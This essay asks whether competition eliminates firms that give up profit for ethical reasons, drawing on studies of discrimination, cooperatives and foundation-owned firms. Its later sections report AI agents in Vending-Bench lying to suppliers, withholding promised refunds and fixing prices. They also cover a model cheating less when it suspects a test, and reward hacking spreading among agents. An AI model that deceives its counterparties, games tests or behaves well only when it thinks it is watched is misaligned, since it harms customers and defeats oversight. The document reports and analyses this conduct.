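Suppose men and women do a job equally well, but the going wage is $50,000 for men and $45,000 for women. One employer would give up as much as $8,000 a year to avoid employing a woman. He acts as if each woman cost him $53,000, so he hires only men. With 100 employees, he gives up $500,000 a year, or five percentage points of return on $10 million in capital. Another employer would give up only $3,000 to avoid employing a woman. He acts as if each woman cost him $48,000, so he hires women and earns more.

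The less prejudiced employers can use their higher profits to expand. As they hire more women, they bid up women's wages. Once the wage gap has narrowed to $1,000, the employer with the all-male staff gives up only $100,000 a year, and if the gap closes, hiring only men costs him nothing. Competition can therefore end unequal pay without eliminating any prejudiced employers. An honest broadband company's return, by contrast, falls as rivals that mislead their customers expand.

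Becker predicted that competition would eliminate discrimination by employers only under certain conditions, which many economists have glossed over, according to *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, 1998). A perfectly competitive market must have enough potential employers who are not prejudiced. If competition is imperfect but new firms can enter, one such employer is enough, provided it does not become less efficient as it grows. If no new firms can enter, discrimination disappears only if unprejudiced buyers can take over the existing ones. According to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker saw the scourge of discrimination*, Becker did not expect competition to eliminate discrimination completely, partly because of customers' preferences. A shop whose customers want to be served by white staff may lose money by hiring anyone else.

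The prediction also depends on what the employer wants. Goldberg (1982), in *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials*, replaced the distaste for one group with a liking for another, and found that employers with such a liking survive in the long run alongside neutral ones. Suppose an employer with $10 million in capital earns 4% by hiring only men and could earn 6% by selling the firm and investing the money elsewhere. If he dislikes working with women, selling means he no longer has to avoid them and earns him $200,000 more a year. If he instead enjoys employing men and values this at $300,000 a year, he keeps the firm, because he would lose more by selling than the extra $200,000.

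Owners with ethical aims differ in the same way. An owner who only wants to avoid deceiving people can sell her broadband company and buy bonds, but one who wants households to have an honest company to buy from has to keep it running, and may accept a 4% return indefinitely.

### Do discriminating employers grow more slowly or fail sooner?

Hellerstein and colleagues matched census records of workers to 3,089 American manufacturing plants. If employers pay women less than their work is worth, plants that employ more women should be more profitable. Among the quarter of plants with the largest shares of their industry's output, those where women's share of the workforce was ten percentage points higher had profit margins about 1.6 points higher. Among the other plants, there was no clear relationship. Becker's model predicts this pattern, because only firms with market power can afford to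 give up profit to discriminate.

The researchers then followed the large plants from 1990 to 1995. Those with more women did not grow significantly faster, and those with fewer women were not significantly more likely to change owners. In the published version of the study, Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (2002) conclude that competition did not harm the discriminating employers over this period.

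However, the estimates are too imprecise to show that selection was absent. At the rates Bottazzi and colleagues found over several years in Italy and France, a margin 1.6 points higher would add 0.5 to 0.7 points to yearly growth, or about 2.5 to 3.6 points over five years. The 95% confidence interval for the American plants' shipment growth runs from about −5 to +4 points. The data are therefore compatible with both no selection and selection at the usual slow rate.

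The evidence on firm survival is clearer. In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2010) studied 29,935 Austrian firms that opened between 1978 and 2003. They had no direct measure of prejudice, so they compared each firm's share of female employees at the end of its first year with its industry's average. The quarter of firms with the lowest shares relative to their industry had an exit rate about 20% higher than firms in the middle. Weber and Zulehner translate this into closing about 18 months earlier, though the conversion is rough because about three quarters of the firms did not close during the study period. Firms with unusually high shares of women survived about as long as those in the middle.

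A small firm can end up with few women by chance, but the link was stronger among firms with at least ten employees, where chance matters less. Weber and Zulehner say Austria had no law against favoring men in private hiring, so legal penalties are an unlikely explanation. Bad management is harder to rule out, since the data don't include profits and a manager who hires badly may also make other mistakes. In the published version, Weber and Zulehner (2014) add that competition within an industry speeds the exit of prejudiced firms.

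Even if prejudice caused these closures, part of the effect may not apply to principled owners. In Weber and Zulehner's model, prejudiced founders overestimate how productive men are. When profits are lower than they expected, they close the firm because they expect worse to come. An owner who knew from the start how much profit honesty would cost would not have this reason to close.

Pager (2016) measured discrimination directly in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* In a 2004 experiment, teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, used equivalent resumes to apply for jobs at 170 New York businesses. White applicants received a callback or an offer 31% of the time, Latino applicants 25% and black applicants 15%. Pager found 139 of the employers in a business database and checked which were still listed in 2010.

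| | Employers in 2004 | Closed by 2010 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against the black applicant | 33 | 12 (36%) | 21 |
| Did not | 106 | 18 (17%) | 88 |

The difference remained after Pager allowed for the employers' size, sales and industry. But the numbers are so small that if two fewer of the discriminating employers had closed, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pager also warns that discrimination may not have caused the closures. Many employers say they hire on gut feeling, and those who do may also make investments that way.

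### Lower survival is not elimination

Pager's results fit Becker's prediction that discriminating employers are more likely to fail, but nearly two thirds of those in the study survived a severe financial crisis. Closures reduced their share of the employers in business from 24% to 19%. The percentages in the table equal yearly exit rates of about 7% for discriminating employers and 3% for the others. At those rates, and with no new employers opening, discriminating employers would take about 50 years to fall from half of all employers to a tenth.

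New employers do open, and some of them discriminate. Weber and Zulehner assume in their model that founders with every degree of prejudice keep entering, so the pay gap between men and women persists even though the most prejudiced firms keep failing. The long-run effect is easy to calculate when exit rates are constant. If half of all new firms discriminate, and these firms close r times as fast as the others, their share of all firms settles at

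1 / (1 + r)

With the Austrian difference in exit rates, r is 1.2 and the share of discriminating employers settles at 45%. The New York rates give an r of about 2.3 and a share of 30%. Discriminating employers would disappear only if people stopped founding such firms or the existing ones stopped discriminating.

Discrimination has lasted, even among the largest American companies. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Distinctively black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9%. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. Each company treated black applicants similarly across locations and over time.

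The gap was smaller at more profitable companies, as Becker's model predicts. It was larger in industries where staff often deal with people, which suggests that some companies were catering to their customers' prejudices. That kind of discrimination may be profitable, so its persistence is weak evidence that firms can keep a costly preference. The experiment tested only the first stage of hiring and cannot show how much profit any company gave up.

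### Nonprofits, cooperatives and foundation-owned companies

Many firms whose owners or members pursue aims other than profit have long competed with ordinary companies. Nonprofits run more than half of the community hospitals in the United States, alongside for-profit hospitals. The nonprofits often keep departments that lose money, such as psychiatric wards.

The survival of nonprofit hospitals does not show that giving up profit is harmless, because the law treats them differently from for-profit ones. Most pay no income or property tax, and they can accept donations and borrow cheaply through tax-exempt bonds. But they cannot raise money by selling shares, and they must keep any surplus. If a nonprofit hospital earns 4% on its capital and reinvests all its earnings, it grows as fast as a for-profit hospital that earns 8% and pays out half. An organization can therefore give up a good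 deal of profit and still keep its market share if it pays nothing out to owners.

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, by Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018), reported that foundation-controlled companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. This fits Dutta and Radner's argument that cautious firms outlast profit maximizers. A controlling foundation can also refuse to sell, which protects the company from a hostile takeover.

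But founders usually hand a company over to a foundation after it has succeeded. A company that has already done well for thirty years would probably survive longer than average under any owner. Foundation ownership also does not require a company to forgo profit. A foundation that owns a brewery may want it to earn as much as possible so that the foundation can give the dividends to science.

The most detailed evidence on survival comes from worker-managed firms in Uruguay, where the workers elect the council that oversees the business, with one vote per member. Economists have suggested several reasons why such firms should fail. One is that members lose their claim on future profits when they leave. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and brings in $15,000 a year for 20 years. Members who plan to retire in five years would receive only $75,000 of that income, so they may vote to pay out the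 money instead. Lenders may also lend less for fear that the members will vote themselves high wages and leave nothing to repay the loan.

In *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, Burdín (2013) tested these predictions with social security records of firms founded between 1997 and 2009. Burdín excluded very small businesses and adjusted for taxes, because worker-managed firms do not pay the employer's payroll tax. In any given month, a worker-managed firm was 29% less likely to close than a conventional firm. If 10% of conventional firms closed each year, at these rates 35 out of 100 would remain after ten years, compared with 48 out of 100 worker-managed firms.

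These firms also keep employment steadier when business conditions change, and Burdín links their longer survival to this. Members who want to protect their jobs can accept lower pay in a bad year, which leaves the firm with more cash. The preference for protecting jobs may therefore make the firm safer, even though it costs some profit.

Self-selection could account for part of the result. At least six people have to agree to found a worker-managed firm, and they usually have trouble raising money, so the groups that succeed may be unusually determined or have unusually good plans. Burdín's statistical models allow for unmeasured differences between firms, but they cannot show what would happen if workers took over an average company. The records also count a firm as closed if another company buys and dissolves it. This could make conventional firms look less successful than they are, although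 Burdín believes such cases are rare.

Worker-managed firms remain a tiny part of the economy despite their good survival record. In the published version of the study, Burdin (2014) concludes that a higher risk of failure cannot explain this, so the main reason is probably that people start few of them or that they stay small.

### Firms that stay open and change their conduct

Some of the Austrian firms seem to have changed their hiring while they stayed in business. Among firms that lasted at least five years, those that started with the fewest women increased their share of women the most. Weber and Zulehner interpret this as employers learning that prejudice costs them money and hiring differently as a result.

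Chance would produce some of the same pattern. A firm with ten employees in an industry where half the workers are women might start with two women because of who applied. Its later hires would bring it closer to the industry average even if the employer had learned nothing. The Austrian evidence for adaptation is therefore weaker than the evidence for earlier closure.

Nonprofit hospitals also adapt to their competitors. In the early 1990s, California began to pay extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Mark Duggan reported in 2002 that nonprofit hospitals responded more strongly to the money in areas with many for-profit hospitals than in areas with few. Differences in their finances did not explain this, and Duggan concluded that nonprofits imitate for-profit hospitals when they compete with them. An organization can therefore keep its legal form while behaving more like its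 rivals. In this case the imitation did not necessarily harm anyone, since treating the poor was profitable.

Worker-managed firms may change in a similar way. Burdín notes economists' argument that a successful cooperative tends to hire non-member employees until it is hard to tell from a conventional company.

Some of the best evidence on plainly wrong conduct comes from New York State, where private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. Car owners want their cars to pass, but a dishonest pass harms everyone who breathes the exhaust. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more of the cars they tested. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

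A garage therefore loses more business from an honest failure when it has competitors nearby. The garages in the study could not compete freely on price, and Dewatripont and Tirole's model also predicts that competition worsens conduct in that situation. The study therefore does not show that competition has the same effect when honest firms can offer a discount.

The comparison is also between garages in different places, so other features of busy neighborhoods could explain part of the difference. But the loss of customers after a failed test suggests a direct reason for leniency. A garage owner can learn that strictness costs money by seeing which customers do not come back, without studying a rival's accounts or waiting for bankruptcy.

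### How much people change in experiments

Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to competition at random. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues asked independent research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They chose 45 of the designs at random and assigned 18,123 online participants to them. Combining many designs guards against a result that depends on one team's choice of task.

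On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If people would otherwise split evenly between honesty and cheating, an effect of that size means fewer than five more in a hundred would cheat. The results also varied a good deal between designs, so we can learn little about competition in general from a single experiment.

Participants in such experiments face small stakes for a short time. They do not risk losing a business or spend years watching less scrupulous competitors prosper, so an owner close to bankruptcy may react much more strongly to competition. On the other hand, a company can use written rules and inspections to maintain its standards, which participants deciding alone usually lack. The experiments are evidence against the idea that competition alone makes most people abandon their principles at once, but they cannot show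 how many firms would give in over ten years.

### Closure or giving in

The evidence on discrimination allows a rough estimate of how often firms would have to abandon an ethical policy for this to reduce the share of honest firms more than closures do. Suppose honest firms make up half of an industry, and 7% of the other firms close each year. If honest firms close 1.2 times as fast, as the Austrian firms with the fewest women did, closures reduce their share by about 0.4 percentage points in a year. Their share would fall by the same amount again if about 0.8% of the surviving honest firms dropped the policy. With the New York ratio of 2.3, between 5% and 6% would have to drop it.

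The lower threshold is probably closer to the truth for an established firm with a modest cost of restraint. The New York employers went through a financial crisis, and the difference in their closure rates may reflect bad management as much as the cost of discrimination. If the lower threshold is right, more honest conduct would disappear because firms abandon it, even slowly, than because the market eliminates honest firms. This conclusion is a judgment, since none of these studies measures how often firms abandon a costly ethical rule. It is most plausible where managers can change the policy quickly and customers punish good conduct immediately, as at the New York garages.

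Closure matters more when the owners treat honesty as absolute and refuse to change the policy. Foundation ownership can keep out a buyer who would end the policy, but it does not stop a manager from relaxing it one sale at a time. Preventing that would take a rule specific enough for the foundation to check whether managers follow it.

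## Does ethical restraint cost profit when AI runs the business?

An ethical instruction lowers profit only if it rules out something profitable that the AI would have done without it. If the broadband company's AI would never have misled anyone, telling it not to mislead people won't reduce profit.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard told AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to run a simulated vending machine business for a year and maximize its profit. They neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports a broad pattern of misconduct, including unpaid refunds and price collusion. Soltes says the agents did these things deliberately to increase profit. An instruction against misconduct would therefore change how such a business behaves. It is less clear whether it would also lower profit, because an agent can be wrong about what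 increases profit.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

The best-known test of this kind is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that studies how AI agents behave over long periods. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine, which it runs for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The instructions tell the model that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), they also tell it to do whatever it takes.

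In the standard test, each model runs its business alone, and Andon averages the results of five or six runs. In another version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and make agreements, but each model is still scored on its own balance.

### The results from 2026

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 in the solo test, beating the previous record of $5,478. It promised customers refunds that it never sent, and in the Arena it fixed prices with its rivals. Claude World reports that avoiding refunds saved the model hundreds of dollars. A saving of $400 would be about 5% of the year's profit.

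OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the next Claude model, Opus 4.7, in the Arena. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods, and GPT-5.5 paid them all while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5 also quoted prices truthfully when it bargained with suppliers, while Opus 4.7 invented competing offers. But GPT-5.5 did join price cartels. In the solo test, Opus 4.7 did better, with $10,937 to GPT-5.5's $7,524.

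Results from two models conflict on whether ethical restraint reduces profit. In May, Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it still fixed prices, but less often, and found no sign of the earlier models' deception. It did much worse than Opus 4.7 in the solo test and lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a competing offer and was the only model to propose price-fixing in its Arena games. It finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which this time refused to join any cartel.

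Claude Opus 5 set a new solo record of $11,182 in July. Reports of this result often confuse the solo test with the Arena, where models compete against each other. Vending Times (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both attribute the figure to the Arena games in which Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. But Andon's leaderboard lists $11,182 as the average for the solo test, which has no rivals to make agreements with, so the broken agreements did not contribute to the record. In the Arena, according to TechFeed, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with about $3,200. Sol broke two agreements and Kimi one.

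Even within the Arena, breaking an agreement did not necessarily bring a lasting gain. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which all three models paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and after the others agreed, it charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. For every bottle sold at the location, Sol would have earned about 22 cents with a third of the customers at the agreed price, but it earned 64 cents by taking all of them. The advantage ended when Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14, and Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5.

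Later models overtook Opus 5. The table gives average balances in the solo test and the conduct Andon reported in either test. Most of the later results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In that post, Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
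|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied, refused refunds, joined or proposed cartels in every Arena game |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented supplier quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
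| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Made false refund promises, fixed prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Told suppliers the truth and paid refunds, but joined some cartels |

The highest and lowest balances in the table both belong to models that were truthful with suppliers. Some gaps between models are also too small to mean much. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon gives margins of error of about $2,100 for Opus 5's balance and $1,200 for Opus 4.7's.

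### Skill and conduct change together

The table compares different models, which may differ in business skill as well as in ethical behavior. Opus 4.8 made several business mistakes that had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership", more than Opus 4.6 had at the end of an average year. It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' even after sales stopped.

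Opus 4.8's weak bargaining is harder to interpret. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. If a drink sells for $2, a model that buys it for 70 cents makes more than twice as much on each sale as one that pays $1.40. Part of Opus 4.7's advantage may have come from the competing offers it invented, but part may also have come from persistence, which is compatible with honesty.

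One change in training may have made Opus 4.8 more honest but also less skilled at business and easier to cheat. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, reports that Anthropic had left out of Opus 4.8 some earlier training in business skills and in resisting agents that try to exploit the model. Andon believes this training had also encouraged dishonest dealing. A business can tell a skilled model not to lie without giving up its skill, so the instruction could reduce earnings far less than the drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 suggests.

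Andon also reran Opus 4.8 with less time to reason, a change with no obvious connection to ethics. The model earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to condense its records more often and forgot more.

Opus 5.5 is another model that behaved better and earned less. It considered colluding with rivals about thirty times and decided against it every time, and it averaged $1,947 less than Opus 5 in the solo test. Refusing to collude cannot explain that difference, because the solo test has no rivals. Honesty toward suppliers or customers cannot explain it either, since Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

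Differences in skill affect profit enough to hide a moderate cost of honesty. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. The best models' scores have been rising by about $820 a month, so paying $400 in refunds over the year would lower a model's score about as much as being released two weeks earlier.

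Some evidence that deception raises profit comes from individual negotiations, where differences in skill are less likely to explain the result. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused its request for $1.00. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. If the machine sold the soda for $2.25, the profit per can rose from $0.90 to $1.25. But the second supplier might have offered about $1.00 in reply to an honest request. GPT-6 Astra's balance shows that a model can do very well in this market without lying.

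### What a clean test needs

A clean test would have the same model run the same business under two sets of instructions, identical except that one also required it to tell suppliers the truth, pay valid refunds and refuse to fix prices. Because the model's skill would be the same in both cases, a difference in average profit would measure the cost of the rules. Testing the rules one at a time would show which are expensive. The experimenters would also have to check that the model followed the rules, because a business that announces a rule but breaks it does not bear the cost of following it.

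Such a test needs many more runs than Andon's usual five or six. Suppose balances vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $2,500, and honesty costs $500 out of a profit of $10,000. The experimenters would need about 390 runs with each set of instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Those runs would cost about $80,000 in total, at the $104 in fees that Andon paid for a one-year run with GPT-6 Sol. With only five runs for each set of instructions, they could reliably detect only a difference of $4,400 or more.

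The choice of competitors would also matter. In the earlier example of two companies competing on price, a company that gave up misleading offers made slightly more profit than before but less than its rival. A test that ran the honest business alone could miss this difference. Putting honest and unrestricted copies of one model in the same market would show how much faster the unrestricted ones accumulate money, and market selection depends on that relative rate.

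In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Sales rose by 6.3% after the training, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. In a similar simulation of election campaigns, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. Deception increased even though El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

El and Zou trained AI models to win sales and measured how their honesty changed. A business owner wants to know how putting honesty first would affect sales. The training may have made the pitches clearer or better suited to the customers as well as more deceptive, so removing the deception might cost much less than 6.3% of sales. The result also suggests that a written instruction may be too weak to keep an AI honest. If a developer has trained an AI to win sales, a broadband company that tells it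 never to mislead anyone may still make some sales through deception. The company would then give up less profit than it expected, because the AI would be less honest with customers than the company had promised.

### What the simulations leave out

A model in Vending-Bench faces little risk of punishment. In the July Arena games, according to Сизов, the simulated management answered every complaint by saying that it might or might not act, and it never did. Outside the simulation, price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and buyers who prove it in court can recover three times what the cartel overcharged them. If a cartel keeps the whole overcharge as profit, it loses money on average when buyers have more than a one-in-three chance of winning such a case, even before fines and legal fees. Many ethical rules forbid things that are also illegal, so the simulated profits overstate what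 a real business would give up by following those rules.

The simulated customers also have short memories. Andon lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the things that affect sales, but not how the business treated people who complained. Suppose a real vending business refuses a $2.50 refund to a regular customer who brings in 80 cents of profit a week. If the customer stops buying for a year, the business loses about $42. Refusing such refunds therefore loses money if more than about 6% of the customers react this way. The simulation also ends after a year, so a supplier who discovers a lie in the last week has no time to raise its prices or warn others. A firm that maximizes profit under Dutta and Radner's definition would count these later losses, but the model in Vending-Bench is instructed to ignore them.

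But restraint could cost more in some businesses than it does in these tests. The broadband company's AI talks to every customer, so it has many more chances to mislead people than a vending machine that sells soda without a conversation. Restraint could also cost more where margins are thin. Refunds worth 1% of sales hardly affect a machine that buys a drink for $1.50 and sells it for $2.15, but they take half the profit of a supermarket that keeps two cents of every dollar of sales.

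The dollar amounts do not convert directly into a cost of restraint, because no ordinary industry returns 1,500% or more on $500. The fraction of profit lost is a better guide. If honesty reduces profit by 5% and a normal firm earns 10% on its capital, restraint costs half a percentage point of return a year. At that cost, selection at the usual speed would take well over a thousand years. But this calculation depends on a guess about Opus 4.6's unpaid refunds, and a ban on lying to suppliers could cost several times as much.

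Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated, so it might treat real customers better. Other models might treat real customers worse than simulated ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 tasks that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

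Suspecting a test can itself reduce an AI's profit. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Someone who looked only at its balance and its good behavior might blame the lower profit on ethics rather than suspicion.

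Andon Labs has begun to let AI run real businesses, which avoids most of these problems. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. One business, called Santa Picked Up, has made four sales and lost $177, and another that prints funeral programs has made two sales and lost $503. With so few sales, profit depends far more on whether a business can find customers than on whether it deceives them.

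## Would AI make selection among firms faster?

The table shows how long constrained firms would take to fall from half the market to a tenth, which is ln(9) divided by the growth gap. A pass-through of 0.2 is a little below the central estimate for established firms, and a pass-through of 2 would apply to firms that invest all their profit plus an equal amount of borrowed money.

| Pass-through | Restraint costs 0.5 points a year | 2 points | 10 points |
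|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,200 years | 550 years | 110 years |
| 1 | 440 years | 110 years | 22 years |
| 2 | 220 years | 55 years | 11 years |

Firms that lose money disappear much sooner. Suppose a company sells $100 million of services a year, normally makes $5 million in profit and has $6 million in reserve. If an ethical limit costs it 7% of sales, it loses $2 million a year and uses up its reserve in three years, whatever the pass-through.

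AI could change every number in these calculations. Existing estimates of pass-through cannot show how AI-run companies would grow, but the earlier models show which changes would matter most.

### Choosing whom to deceive

AI may raise the cost of restraint. The misleading sale described earlier brings in $100 but has a 50% chance of losing later business worth $300. A salesperson who cannot tell which customers will find out does best to mislead nobody, so a rule of honesty costs nothing. An AI that could predict exactly who will find out would mislead only the others. With 100 customers, it would mislead 50 and earn $5,000 more than an honest firm. Even if the AI could only sort customers into one half with a 20% chance of finding out and another with an 80% chance, misleading the first half would still earn it an extra $2,000 on average.

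Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made this point more generally in a December 2025 talk. Millidge described rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for people who cannot work out every time whether stealing would benefit them. An AI that can work this out needs the rule less.

Customers can use AI too. If their AI reads every contract and raises the chance of discovery above one third for everyone, the misleading sale stops being profitable and honesty no longer reduces the seller's profit. The seller has some advantage because it can spread the cost of a better AI over thousands of sales, unless customers share a service that checks contracts for them.

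### Firms that can copy themselves

Winter argued that selection can favor a profitable rule only if the rule lasts and stays with the firm as it grows. Human firms often don't meet these conditions. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen observes that companies differ and markets select among them, but companies cannot replicate themselves. A new division may lack whatever made its parent successful. Branwen uses this to explain why the descendants of one superb company from 50 years ago do not fill every industry today.

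Software can be copied exactly. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies that copy their best engineers, their managers and whole teams that work well together. He was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. If an AI could do the tasting, the baker who could not taste every batch in twenty shops would no longer need to.

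Exact copying would make selection more complete, but not necessarily faster. Suppose honest firms grow two percentage points a year more slowly than others, and each year 5% of the firms of each kind switch to the other policy by accident, perhaps because a new manager does not know why a rule exists. The honest share then settles at 45%, since accidents keep creating honest firms. If copying reduces the accidental switching to 0.1% a year, the honest share eventually falls to about 5%, but the fall from 50% to 10% still takes about 134 years.

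Copying an AI also protects honesty inside the firm. A company that doubles its human sales force has to teach new hires why it turns some sales away, whereas copies of an AI already have the rule for refusing those sales and keep it until someone deletes it.

Copying could speed up selection by raising pass-through. Patel's companies would avoid Penrose's shortage of experienced managers by turning capital into computing power, and computing power into managers. But a broadband company would still have to lay cables, and its owners would still want to be paid. If owners take out 60% of the profit and the firm does not borrow, pass-through cannot exceed 0.4. At that ceiling, a restraint that costs two percentage points would take about 275 years to reduce the share of honest firms to a tenth.

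Copying between firms is a greater danger to principled founders. If AI lets rivals copy a new business within weeks, founders lose most of the surplus that, in Dutta and Radner's model, lets them give up some profit. Patel expects companies to keep some protection, because General Motors could create an AI equal to any Tesla engineer but could not recreate Tesla's data from millions of hours of driving. A founder who owns data like this could still give up some profit for their principles.

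### Cheaper entry and faster growth

If AI makes companies cheap to start, new competitors will push margins down. Suppose the company with the 5% margin has an ethical limit that costs it 2% of sales. It earns 3% and can continue indefinitely. If new competitors reduce the normal margin to 1%, it loses 1% of sales a year and uses up its reserve in six years. Cheaper entry could therefore eliminate a firm with moderate ethical limits within a decade, even if pass-through stays as low as it is now.

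More entry also makes an industry's conduct depend more on what new founders choose. Suppose again that honest firms start with half the market and grow two percentage points a year more slowly than the rest, and that new firms replace 5% of the industry's capital each year. If half of the new capital goes to honest firms, their share never falls below 40%, as in the earlier example of new firms that bring back a worse rule. If only 10% does, their share falls to 10% in about 43 years, or 29 years if the rate of entry doubles. With no entry, the growth gap alone would take 110 years to reduce their share that far.

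Most of this faster change comes from founders' decisions, but many founders may never consciously make one. Someone who rents an AI salesperson will often keep its default instructions, so the AI company that writes them could influence honesty in the industry more than decades of competition would.

Faster economic growth affects market shares only if it widens the gap between firms' returns, as it would if AI multiplied those returns. If honesty costs a firm 5% of its profit, a firm that earns 10% a year on its capital gives up half a percentage point a year, which corresponds to 2,200 years in the table at a pass-through of 0.2. If AI raised the normal return to 100%, honesty would cost five percentage points a year and the time would fall to 220 years. But such high returns would attract competitors, so they would probably last only in industries that are new or hard to enter.

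### Agents that learn to cheat from each other

A firm can become less honest without losing customers if its AI agents pick up misconduct from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how easily this happens. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The only other option was to cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, and their instructions forbade this.

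When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, which showed whether the system had accepted each submission. In teams, 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94% cheated when it included a cheating submission that had been accepted.

Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer let through only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. When the record showed an accepted cheat with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the note. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. They also learn a method that works from the record, which would explain why they copied even rejected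 cheats.

Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%.

In Price's equation, this counts as change within firms rather than selection among them, and it is far faster than anything in the table. A sales department could accidentally reproduce Vaid's conditions by setting a target that no honest agent can reach and counting misleading sales as successes. The target resembles the faulty test, and the counting resembles the accepted label. The owner of an honest broadband company could keep the instruction never to mislead customers and still find that most of the company's agents ignore it.

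The effect might not be this strong in business. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. Cheating also did not always last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But the figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and in the networks no agent cheated on the second problem. A firm that often starts fresh agents might therefore stop much of the spread.

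The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and whenever it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. But it lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench, so good conduct in one kind of work does not guarantee good conduct in another.

Agents at rival companies usually cannot read each other's records, so this kind of imitation would probably spread mostly within firms. It could also spread between firms if an AI company trained its next model on successful work from many customers.

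### Giant firms and shared models

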